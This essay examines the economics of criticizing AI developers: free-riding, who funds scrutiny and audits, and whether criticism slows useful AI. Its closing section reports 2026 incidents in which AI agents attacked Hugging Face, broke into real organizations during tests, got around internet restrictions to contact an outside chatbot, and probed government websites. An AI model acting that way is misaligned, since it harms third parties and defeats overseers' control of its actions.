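Suppose an extra month of testing would cost $30 million and prevent $20 million of harm. The testing isn't worth it, but a critic who would be slightly safer and pay nothing has a reason to demand it. Now suppose the same testing would prevent $100 million of harm, of which only $10 million would fall on the company through lawsuits and lost customers. The testing is then well worth it, but the company would lose $20 million by doing it, so it has a reason to refuse.

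More generally, let C be the cost of a safeguard, B the harm it would prevent and s the share of that harm that would fall on the developer. The safeguard is worthwhile if B is greater than C. A selfish developer that pays the whole cost will adopt it only if sB is greater than C. A selfish critic who pays nothing will want it if it makes him even slightly safer. So the developer will reject some worthwhile safeguards, and the critic will demand some that cost more than the harm they prevent.

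The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that companies may have too little incentive to reduce harms that fall on other people, or that are delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of an AI system that creates intimate images of people without their consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm, and many may never have used the company's product.

The worry about critics also has some support. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety makes companies invest more in it, but a strict minimum reduces profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. People who wait longer for a useful product lose out too. A critic who wants a stricter rule should be able to say roughly how large the losses would be and who would bear them.

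The two biases don't have equal effects, however, because the developer usually decides how much testing to do. An excessive demand does little harm until a company or a legislature gives in to it, whereas a developer that tests too little can release its model right away. Many critics and developers are also less selfish than this example assumes. Chloe gives up her evenings, and developers sometimes pause training at considerable cost. The fact that critics don't pay shows only that they might ask for too much, so somebody still has to estimate the costs and benefits of each proposal.

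### Do developers free-ride on each other?

In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, the philosopher Tim Juvshik applied the free-rider problem to AI companies. *AI exemplifies the 'free rider' problem* argued that if some companies paused voluntarily, others could keep working and get ahead. The companies that kept working would also eventually share the benefits of safer and more open development, even though only the careful companies had made sacrifices for it.

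Developers have described much the same problem. OpenAI warned in 2019 that competition could lead companies to invest too little in safety even if each would prefer to be careful. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) warned of a "race to the bottom" and proposed that the leading companies work together on safety research. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is limited evidence that these work in the long term.

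Free-riding on a competitor's research is very different from free-riding on its caution. If a reckless company copies a safety technique that a careful one has published, its model gets safer and the careful company still has the technique. This kind of free-riding is mostly good for the public, unless it discourages the careful company from doing more research or the technique also makes models more powerful.

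*On closed-door AI safety research* does describe a possible advantage of secrecy. A less careful company that can't copy the research may have to hire its own safety staff, who might understand the work better, leaving it less money for capabilities. But its models would be less safe until those staff caught up, and the company might never hire them.

Caution is harder to copy without losing business. A company that delays a launch for more testing loses customers to a competitor that doesn't. The competitor may also benefit from public trust that the careful company has earned.

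The principle of fair play applies more naturally to a developer that keeps cutting corners while its competitors hold back than it does to critics. In another example from Cullity, pollution from fishing boats is damaging the catch in a lake. Everyone who fishes there agrees to stop polluting and help pay for a cleanup, except one man, who says he never asked for the benefit. Cullity thinks he is being unfair. The developer looks a lot like this man, since it adds to the danger and could follow the same rule as the others. It would also have a duty not to endanger people even if no other company held back.

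In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model when AI companies would hold back without a law. Two companies that care only about profit each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the leading company gets too far ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high enough, constant racing is no longer stable, and the leader has a reason to stop until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, either racing or restraint can be stable.

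So selfish companies don't always free-ride on each other's caution. But the companies in this model care only about their own profits, so harm to everyone else gives them no further reason to stop. Restraint is also harder to sustain if they can hide what their internal models can do, because a company can build a bigger lead before its competitor notices. Outsiders who reliably revealed those capabilities would therefore help developers that want to hold back.

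In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies the period from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In his main scenario, three competing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. With a common limit on research, set to maximize the companies' joint payoff, the period lasts 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 4.1%. The 18 months and the 75% come from another group's worked example, and Gan assumed many of the other numbers, so these figures are not forecasts.

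If only one company follows the limit, its competitors slow down only part of the way, and the reduction in risk is much smaller. Gan also finds that free-riding is only part of the problem. Each company ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, but it also wants to win the market, so it would have a reason to hurry even if it fully counted that danger. The contest to win accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and the common limit, averaged over two ways of doing the calculation. In a milder scenario, with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, it accounts for 44%.

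The White House Accord does little about this, according to Gan. Its audits could reduce risk, but it sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Juvshik argued in 2023 that voluntary promises would not be enough and that rules needed enforcement, such as large fines or the power to shut down a dangerous experiment. He also warned that one country's rules would allow companies elsewhere to free-ride, so effective rules would need international cooperation.

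## Who pays for scrutiny of developers?

Much of the outside scrutiny of AI developers depends on donations, public money and volunteer work. Most of the people and companies that benefit from it, including the developers, pay little or nothing, so critics could in turn accuse them of free-riding. A law requiring audits could make developers pay, but a company that pays its own auditor has some power over what the auditor reports.

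### Who benefits without paying?

In May 2024, Google's new AI search feature told someone whose cheese wouldn't stick to their pizza to add about an eighth of a cup of nontoxic glue to the sauce. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes et al., 2025) recounts how the answer spread on social media, news outlets picked it up, and Google improved the feature. Whoever posted the answer couldn't limit the improvement to people who paid for it, so scrutiny that leads to a repair is a public good, like a streetlight.

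Several groups can use it for free:

- Users get a safer product without having tested anything.
- Governments can base rules on test results that a charity paid for.
- Rival developers can learn from each other's embarrassments. Once researchers had shown how to make GPT-3.5 leak phone numbers, any company could try the same trick on its own model.
- The criticized developer gets a fault report that it might otherwise have paid someone to write. It may also get bad headlines, so it won't always feel like a beneficiary.

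This doesn't mean everyone who benefits owes the critics money. The fair-play argument that excuses critics also excuses a Google user who never asked anyone to look for recipes that include glue. It is a weaker excuse for a developer that recruits unpaid testers and uses their reports, because that developer sought the benefit.

### Why would anyone pay to police others?

Second-order free-riding means leaving the policing of others to somebody else. It is hard to avoid because punishing someone burdens the punisher, so each member of a group would rather leave it to another (Price 2002). Toshio Yamagishi studied this in 1986 with experiments in which people could pay into a fund that penalized whoever contributed least to the group.

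The best-known experiments are in Fehr and Gächter's *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999). People played in groups of four, and each received 20 tokens per round. Every token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so the group got 1.6 tokens back but the contributor lost 0.6. In some rounds, people could then see what the others had contributed and pay to reduce one another's earnings.

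Suppose three members contribute everything and the fourth, Max, keeps his 20 tokens. The three earn 24 each and Max earns 44. Dana, one of the three, spends 4 tokens to punish Max, which cuts his earnings by 30%, or about 13 tokens. If the punishment leads Max to contribute everything in the next round, all four earn 32. The three original contributors each gain 8 tokens, but only Dana paid for the punishment.

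Dana at least comes out ahead if the group stays together. Fehr and Gächter also ran a version that reshuffled 24 people into new groups after every round. Dana would then have only about a 13% chance of being grouped with Max in the next round, and she wouldn't know if she was. A selfish person wouldn't punish anyone in that version, and if everybody was selfish and knew the others were too, nobody would contribute either.

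People punished free-riders anyway. Without punishment, between 53% and 75% of participants contributed nothing in the final round. With it, average contributions stayed between 50% and 95% of what people had, and in groups that kept the same members, 82.5% of participants contributed everything in the final round. Fehr and Gächter attribute the punishment largely to anger at free-riders. Similar anger may explain why people investigate AI companies for little or no pay, but investigating a developer can take months, while punishing Max takes a few tokens and a few seconds.

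Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) note in *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* that punishment raises contributions but usually brings the group little or no net gain, because it is costly and sometimes hits the people who contributed most. Critics can also make the mistake of punishing those who contribute most, for instance by giving the worst publicity to the one company that published an alarming test.

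One punisher is often enough, just as one person can report a chatbot's fault for everybody. Diekmann and Przepiorka (2015), in *Punitive preferences, monetary incentives and tacit coordination in the punishment of defectors*, tested this with groups in which one member could steal from the other three. Any one of the three could pay to get everyone's money back. When acting was worth the cost and the cost was the same for all three, somebody acted in 73% of thefts. When the cost was slightly lower for one of them, somebody acted in 81%, and it was mostly that person. The member with the lowest cost usually acted even at a loss.

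Scrutiny of AI developers looks a lot like that pattern. Much of it falls to a few specialists who already know how to do it. This arrangement is efficient, but everyone else may assume that the specialists are still at work after they have stopped. Zach Stein-Perlman's ratings project became inactive, and no obvious successor has taken over all its work.

Having more bystanders doesn't necessarily make it more likely that someone will act. Suppose several victims of a thief face the same choice, and stopping him would cost any one of them half of what he stole from them. In theory, the chance that anyone acts is about 65% with three victims and falls toward 50% as their number grows, because each becomes more confident that somebody else will do it. So even if many of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users notice a fault, few may report it.

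These experiments are also relevant to whether critics who do no safety work can be useful. In a theoretical analysis, *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation in policing others was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in the original task, and concluded that hypocrisy might help collective action get started. A critic who demands safety tests but has never run one may be a hypocrite of this kind.

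### When is it worth paying for a report on a developer?

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues model this choice for users of AI. Each developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, which costs less to make. A user can refuse AI, adopt it blindly, follow free reports that are no better than a coin toss, or pay for good reports and adopt only what they recommend.

The model uses six quantities. The values here are invented to make the arithmetic easy, so the results are illustrations and not estimates.

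| Symbol | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Chance that a good report is correct | 0.9 |
| b_c | What a developer earns when a user adopts its product | 4 |
| c_c | Extra cost of making the product safe | 1 |
| b_u | What a user gains from a safe product | 4 |
| c_u | What a user loses from an unsafe product | 6 |
| c_i | What a user pays for a good report | 0.5 |

Start with the developer. Let g be the share of users who follow good reports, and suppose the rest adopt blindly. Per user, the developer can expect:

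- if it is safe: (1 − g)b_c + gq·b_c − c_c
- if it is unsafe: (1 − g)b_c + g(1 − q)b_c

The blind adopters bring in the same income in both cases, so they cancel out. Safety pays when

g(2q − 1)b_c > c_c.

With the example values this becomes 3.2g > 1, so safety pays once just over 31% of users follow good reports. The other 69% or so get safer products without paying for any reports. (The threshold is the same if they refuse AI or follow the coin-toss reports, since they still treat safe and unsafe developers alike.)

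Criticism has to be accurate enough to give developers a reason to be careful, however many people listen. If q falls to 0.6, the condition becomes 0.8g > 1, which is impossible because g can't exceed 1. A developer would then earn more by being unsafe even if every user paid for reports and followed them. With these values, safety can be more profitable only if reports are right more than 62.5% of the time.

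Now take the user. Let y be the share of developers that are safe. Paying for reports has one advantage over blind adoption: the user avoids a fraction q of the unsafe products. It also has two costs, the price of the reports and the safe products that they wrongly warn against. So paying is better than adopting blindly when

(1 − y)q·c_u − y(1 − q)b_u > c_i.

With the example values, this is true only while y is below about 0.84. Above that, so few products are unsafe that the reports cost more than they save, so once scrutiny has worked, users no longer have a reason to pay for it. But if most users stop paying and g drops below 31%, developers have a reason to cut corners again.

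At the other extreme, if fewer than about 26% of developers are safe, users do better by avoiding AI. Paying is a user's best choice only between those two points. Following the coin-toss reports is never the best choice. It gives a user exactly half the result of blind adoption, so blind adoption is better when that result is a gain, and avoiding AI is better when it is a loss.

If 90% of developers are safe, second-order free-riding is also worth about 0.3 to a user, because a blind adopter can expect to gain 3 and a user who pays for scrutiny about 2.7. If nobody had ever paid and every developer was unsafe, the blind adopter would lose 6, so her gain depends on the users who paid, even though they now do worse than she does.

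### Did the simulated users keep paying?

In the simulations, users and developers tended to switch to whatever strategy was earning others more. When scrutiny worked, it came and went in cycles. Users paid for good reports, and developers became safer. Users then stopped paying and adopted everything, and unsafe developers took advantage of them, which made the reports valuable again.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried 1,172,286 starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6% of them instead ended in collapse, with every developer unsafe and every user refusing AI. In one setting, the market cycled if half the developers were safe at first but collapsed if only 45% were. Collapse is hard to reverse because a lone developer that becomes safe pays the extra cost and still has no customers.

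A separate set of simulations, with a small population of typically 100 users and 50 developers, was more encouraging. The users and developers sometimes tried a different strategy at random, and eventually enough of them did this at once that the population regularly escaped from collapse. Real companies and customers also experiment, so the 38.6% figure may overstate the chance of a permanent collapse. In both kinds of simulation, scrutiny fails if the reports are too inaccurate, or if either the reports or safety cost too much.

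The model is limited because it assumes that each user follows only one source, that no outlet is biased for or against AI, and that there is no government. It also assumes that unsafe products harm only the people who adopt them, so it probably overstates what users would pay for scrutiny of dangers to other people.

It also assumes that only paying users learn what a report concludes. In practice, people who would pay for a warning may hear it for free on social media. This makes reports harder to sell but spreads their effect, since a developer loses customers who hear the warning whether or not they paid for it.

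The Future of Life Institute, itself a critic of AI developers, supported this research on critics with a small grant. The grant doesn't affect the derivations, which anyone can check from the payoffs. It is more relevant to the choice of what to include in the model.

### Would critics bother to investigate?

In that model, good reports always exist, and users only decide whether to buy them. In the companion study, *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) examine when journalists and other commentators would do the investigating. The Future of Life Institute funded the workshop that produced the study.

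A commentator who investigates pays a cost and is always right. One who doesn't investigate is wrong with some probability. Being right earns a reputational reward, and being wrong brings a penalty, but both depend on how many users follow the commentator's advice. Investigating pays if

(share of users who follow) × (chance of being wrong without investigating) × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong) > cost of investigating.

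Suppose a lazy commentator is wrong half the time, the reward and penalty are 1 each, and an investigation costs 0.5. The left side then equals the share of users who follow, so more than half must follow. If an investigation costs 5, the condition fails even if every user follows. A reporter can easily check whether a chatbot recommends glue, but finding out whether a company's training rewarded its model for cheating takes much more work. Reputation alone will probably support the first investigation far more often than the second.

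The weakest assumption is that audiences reward accuracy. A commentator's followers may prefer to hear that AI companies are reckless, or that their critics are hysterical, and may never learn that a claim was false. In that case, a commentator who spends time and money on a careful investigation gets no reward for it.

Governments can free-ride as well. In the simulations by Balabanova and colleagues, when commentators investigated developers reliably, regulators had little need to check developers themselves and mostly stopped doing so. But commentators can't fine developers, and if they lose their audience, the regulator may no longer have staff who know what to look for.

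### Who pays in practice?

Nonprofits do much of the specialized work, and their main donor, Coefficient Giving, gets most of its funds from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. This is useful to know when reading a nonprofit's report about the company, though it doesn't show that any nonprofit has been lenient.

Relying on a few donors is risky even if they never interfere. Sam Bankman-Fried's charitable fund had promised money to AI safety researchers, but it stopped paying when his cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. A donor can also lose interest, perhaps because the field has started to look safe, much like the users who stop paying above 84%. METR spread the risk a little in 2024 by winning about $17 million through the Audacious Project, which brings several donors together.

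*Solving the second-order free rider problem in a public goods game* (Ozono, Jin and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment with a similar arrangement, in which members of a group could pool money to support a leader who alone could punish the others. One person has the job of policing, but the members still have to decide whether to contribute, and each may hope that the rest will. Nonprofits have largely avoided this problem by raising money from rich donors instead of the public, which has made them more dependent on those donors.

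Taxpayers fund government testers. Britain put an initial £100 million into the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, whose findings also help protect people in countries that contributed nothing. Those countries are free-riding too, but Britain has its own reasons to want the information, and sharing it costs little.

METR accepts free model access and computing credits from developers but doesn't take money from them for its evaluations. This protects its independence, but it also means that a developer can get a credible outside assessment while donors pay the assessors' salaries. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, accepted computing credits from OpenAI but no pay. An evaluator that charged developers would end this subsidy but would have a reason to keep them happy.

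Developers pay for some fault-finding. In 2024 Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to people who found a single way around its safeguards that worked on many dangerous questions. Such rewards are useful, but the company chooses which faults qualify, and someone who searches for a month without success usually gets nothing. The rewards also don't fund research into whether the company kept its promises.

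Other testers get early access to a product instead of money. On 26 November 2024, a group of artists who had been testing OpenAI's video generator, Sora, put a tool online that let anyone use Sora. OpenAI shut off access after about three hours. In an open letter, the artists said that hundreds of people were providing unpaid bug testing and feedback to a company worth $150 billion. They also objected that OpenAI had to approve every video before they could share it. They wrote that they were not against AI as an artistic tool but felt that OpenAI was using them for publicity.

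OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary, with no obligation to give feedback or use the tool, and that hundreds of artists had helped it prioritize features and safeguards. The artists had agreed to the terms and got to use Sora before almost everyone else. But OpenAI invited them and, by its own account, benefited from their advice, so it accepted a benefit more clearly than an ordinary critic does. Much of the testing was about whether Sora was useful for making films, so only part of it counts as safety work.

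The protest also showed how little control unpaid testers have over what they help to produce. An employee who dislikes the terms can ask for a raise or join a union, whereas the artists' main options were to complain or leave. Developers should expect some testers to leave if valuable work remains unpaid.

### Could the law make developers pay?

If developers must have regular audits, scrutiny no longer depends on donors or on users buying reports. The audits continue even when most developers are safe, which is when users in the model stop paying for scrutiny. Requiring audits of every developer is also fairer to careful companies, because their competitors can't save money by skipping them.

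Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits of frontier developers. California's AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025, provides for a public register of people and firms that audit AI systems, and for a way to report their misconduct. The two ideas work well together because a register doesn't create demand for audits on its own, and requiring audits does little good if a company can hire a friend with no expertise.

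*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested how people might come to support something similar. Participants in groups of five could punish free-riders individually afterward, or pay €0.50 in advance for a "police" that would fine every free-rider. At first, few people used either method. Then the researchers changed the rules so that people who contributed to the project but didn't pay for punishment faced the same fines as free-riders. On average, a majority of the group paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds.

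In groups that had only the police option, average earnings fell by about a third after the change, because people had to pay for the police even when there was nobody to catch. Traulsen and colleagues chose the costs to match an earlier mathematical model, and a cheaper police force would have wasted less. But audits have the same drawback, because much of the money will go on checking companies that did nothing wrong. Customers may pay part of that bill through higher prices.

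The larger risk is that auditors come to depend on the companies they audit. The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan reported that these auditors put the share of factories breaking the limit for particles in smoke at 7%, when the true figure was 59%.

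The researchers worked with the state's regulator to test an alternative on a randomly chosen group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors at random, a central fund paid them a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. Later the auditors also got a bonus for accuracy. Because the factories could no longer buy a good result, the auditors began to report much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

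This is strong evidence that it matters who hires the auditor, though smoke is easier to measure than a model's tendency to deceive people. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors, which AI doesn't yet have. With only three or four to choose from, a developer would soon know them all. Paying auditors from a common fund and having someone else recheck their work would be possible sooner.

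Developers could supply that fund through a compulsory fee. American national banks already pay fees that cover the cost of their main federal supervisor, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. But fees also make a supervisor dependent on the firms it oversees if those firms can switch to another one. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched to another federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and also relied on fees. Developers that could pick any auditor from a state register would have a similar choice.

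Somebody also has to check that the state enforces its own rules, and this is another public good. *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, by Kamei, Putterman and Tyran, reports experiments in which people kept helping to run a system of penalties when it cost them little relative to the benefit. A public register might help by making it easier to see who audited which company. The simulations by Balabanova and colleagues also suggest that critics with small budgets could report on regulators instead of developers. When commentators did this reliably, regulators generally kept doing their work unless it was very expensive.

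## Does criticism slow beneficial work?

Criticism has probably delayed some useful AI products, but there is little sign that it has slowed AI as a whole. Investment, revenue and measured ability all rose steeply between the best-known call for a pause, in 2023, and late 2026. Accidents and internal tests did more than critics to cause the pauses in 2026. Whether a delay does more harm than good depends on what people lose by waiting and on whether anyone uses the time to make AI safer.

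### What is wrong with delay?

If AI helps doctors cure a disease in 2035 instead of 2034, the delay harms the people who die of it in between. Nobody can name them, so no reporter interviews them, while someone harmed by a faulty chatbot can go to the press or to court. Public debate may therefore give too little weight to the harms of waiting. A critic can be right about a fault and still do more harm than good if fixing it delays beneficial work for long enough.

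Some people who warn about AI also take seriously the concern that criticism slows beneficial work. Lichtenberg (2025) reports in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* that Amodei became emotional about his father's death during a 2025 dispute over regulation. His father had died of an illness that became far more treatable a few years later.

Criticism could slow beneficial work by scaring off investors or users, getting companies to withdraw or withhold useful products, prompting badly designed laws, or using up staff time.

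### Do warnings scare off investors and users?

Jensen Huang has most prominently claimed that criticism slows beneficial work. In January 2026 he complained that "we're scaring people from making the investments in AI that makes it safer", TechSpot reported. In the spring he said warnings could put students off software engineering just when America needs more engineers (Ma, 2026, *Jensen Huang says some CEOs have a ‘God complex’*). By the summer he was saying that scaring workers and companies away from AI was more dangerous than the disasters people predict, according to Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist*.

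Huang profits from investment in AI whether or not it makes AI safer. He told Axios that some companies invoke safety because they hope for regulations that favor them. It is fair to suspect self-interest, but the suspicion applies equally to a chip seller who opposes regulation and to a charity that raises money by warning of catastrophe.

Nvidia's revenue is evidence against the broad version of Huang's claim. Its quarterly revenue reached $96.2 billion in July 2026, up 106% in a year, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). Warnings could still have reduced investment in safety specifically, but Huang offered no figures for it. They could just as easily increase it, since fear of catastrophe is the main reason some donors fund safety research.

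The public distrusts AI. Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which nearly half of adults under 30 said AI does more harm than good, and a Quinnipiac poll in which more than three-quarters of Americans said they trust it only rarely or sometimes. But AI use kept rising, so distrust hasn't stopped most people from using it.

Data centers are a better example. The investor Gavin Baker argued in August 2026 that Amodei's warnings had fueled the public's negative view of AI, which contributes to local opposition to data center construction (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). A canceled data center is a concrete loss to a developer, but the neighbors may oppose it simply because they are worried about noise, water and their electricity bills. Amodei replied that warnings were not the main cause of the backlash and called it "fundamentally a crisis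 of trust". He has an interest too, since Baker blamed him. Nobody seems to have measured how much of the opposition comes from warnings.

### Do companies withdraw useful products?

The clearest case is Galactica, a language model for science that Meta released as a public demo in November 2022. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), Meta had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers and said it could summarize research, solve math problems and write encyclopedia articles. But it also wrote convincing nonsense, and Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worried that it would produce authoritative-looking papers full of errors. Another researcher, Willie Agnew, found that it returned nothing for "queer theory", "racism" or "AIDS".

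Meta took the demo down after three days. Vice's *Facebook pulls its new AI for science because it's broken and terrible* quotes a tweet in which Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that people could no longer have fun by casually misusing it, and asked, "Happy?" The tweet leaves little doubt that criticism caused the withdrawal.

The public lost less than this suggests. Meta disabled only the demo, and the model's code was still available for anyone to use, according to The Conversation's *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*. Scientists without the skill to run the model did lose a tool, though an unreliable one. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which also made things up. It drew many of the same complaints, but OpenAI kept it online and gained an enormous number of users.

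Meta might have avoided the trouble over its Galactica demo by delaying the release. A letter in a newsletter, *Meta released and quickly withdrew a demo of its Galactica language model*, supported the researchers but favored a fuller assessment before release. Galactica was bound to attract stricter criticism than a general chatbot because Meta had presented it as an aid to science, where a false citation does particular damage.

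Companies also held models back before 2023, for various reasons:

- In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 but withheld the full version, saying people might misuse it, for instance to write fake news. It released the model in stages over nine months. Critics didn't cause this delay. Many researchers criticized OpenAI for not releasing the model sooner.
- Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public for about two years. In December 2022 its executives told staff that Google had more reputation to lose than a start-up, according to CNBC. Fear of bad publicity is partly an effect of critics in general, so this is probably the best example of criticism delaying a widely useful product.
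- Anthropic chose not to release Claude in 2022. It was worried about setting off a race, which is a safety critic's concern, but its founders already shared it.

The loss from these delays is hard to estimate. Early chatbots were less reliable than later ones, so the public lost much less from two years without LaMDA than it would from two years without a 2026 model.

### Does alarm produce bad laws?

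David Sacks, formerly Donald Trump's AI adviser, argued in August 2026 that an AI regulator would be a "DMV for AI", with long queues of models waiting for tests. He said this would handicap America against China. Kahn replied that restaurants and carmakers compete vigorously under safety rules, and that China's rules on labeling AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. Those examples show that regulation needn't destroy an industry, but not that a particular AI law would do more good than harm.

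Amodei also said Anthropic tries to support rules that slow frontier developers while favoring smaller ones, for example by exempting companies below a certain revenue. Such exemptions answer part of the complaint about start-ups, but they don't help a patient who is waiting for a frontier developer's product.

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2022), by The Anh Han and co-authors, models several teams racing to dominate some use of AI. Each team can take precautions, which are slow and expensive, or skip them and risk a setback. Penalties for skipping precautions can help when setbacks are likely enough that society does better if everyone is careful. When setbacks are unlikely, society does better if the technology arrives sooner, and the same penalties reduce the total benefit.

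So a law that treats every AI product as dangerous would do harm where the product is fairly safe. Han and co-authors suggest letting teams choose whether to promise to be careful, and punishing only those that break their promise. In their model, this works well for short races. Outside the model, a company can refuse to promise or withdraw its promise when it becomes inconvenient, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The model also shows only that over-regulation could be harmful, not that any existing law has gone too far.

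Italy's temporary block on ChatGPT provides some evidence. On March 31, 2023, the country's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky first reported that Italian programmers' output fell by around 50% for two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get around the block. Their later analysis of over 36,000 programmers found more mixed effects. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones did worse on routine tasks. The order was about privacy, not catastrophic risk, and four weeks is too short to show what a lasting ban would do.

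### Does answering critics take up too much time?

There is hardly any evidence on whether criticism slows beneficial work. A company with thousands of employees can easily spare a few to fill in a questionnaire, but critics' questions tend to go to its safety researchers, who are few and hard to replace. A researcher who spends a month writing answers for ratings projects can't spend that month looking for dangerous faults, and there may be nobody else to do it.

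Bad regulation could make this worse. Bostrom (2026) warns in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that compliance and box-ticking could crowd out work that reduces risk. But a good question from outside can save time by pointing staff to a fault. Developers could help settle the matter by publishing how many hours their safety teams spend answering outsiders and what they fix as a result.

### What can drug approval add?

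Economists have measured the harm from delay much better for medicines. In 1992 Congress let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) charge drug companies fees, which it used to hire more reviewers and reach decisions faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005) that the quicker access saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even on a pessimistic view of the risks, they put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at no more than about 56,000 years.

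The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. Drug companies had already run trials before the FDA's review began, so there was good evidence of the benefits, whereas the benefits of an AI model that nobody has used yet are mostly a guess. Drugs also mainly harm people who take them, and a regulator can order them off the market, but nobody can recall a model once thieves have copied it.

The FDA also got faster largely by hiring reviewers, and it still required trials. This suggests that paying for enough testers could address Sacks's worry about queues. Caution sometimes saves lives as well. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly asking for more evidence, while the drug was causing severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere.

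### Did the 2023 letter slow anything?

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed. No major developer is known to have paused because of it. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, but he criticized the letter for lacking technical detail. Elon Musk signed it and launched his own AI company the same year.

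Models have become far more capable since then. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a figure of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, though METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The best score on the research group Epoch AI's index of general ability rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026.

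AI companies' revenue and investment have also grown. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $6 billion in 2024 and had passed $40 billion by August 2026, according to The Business Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026). Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $65 billion, more than seven times its level at the end of 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend about $725 billion on data centers and other capital projects in 2026, up 77% in a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026).

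These figures show that critics have not brought AI to a standstill, but growth might have been modestly faster without them. Some warnings also sped AI up.

They do not measure benefits either. In a post in August 2026, Amodei wrote that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, is that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He added that promising to cure cancer has become a cliché and that actually curing it would win back trust (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026), he also endorsed a central regulator like the one that American brokerage firms fund to police themselves.

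His admission weakens the case against critics. If companies with hundreds of billions of dollars to spend haven't yet delivered the largest benefits, criticism is unlikely to be the main obstacle. New medicines need laboratory work and patient trials, which take years however good the AI is. But the benefits may need more time, in which case a long pause now would still postpone them.

### What caused the pauses of 2026?

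Developers did slow some of their work in 2026, soon after things went wrong.

OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. It later announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. Kahn reported that OpenAI said it introduced new safety controls because of the attack and because Astra, which it had not yet released, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework.

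Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly set up tests. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks.

On September 20 an OpenAI agent got around internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. Days later, the press reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits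 in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

The timing suggests that incidents and tests were the main causes. The 2023 letter had led to no pause in more than three years, while the attack on Hugging Face led to one within weeks. OpenAI also had strong reasons of its own to stop, because a company whose agents break into other companies risks lawsuits and lost customers. The employees' "Pacing the Frontier" statement also came out in July, but the pauses addressed particular faults and were much narrower than a general slowdown.

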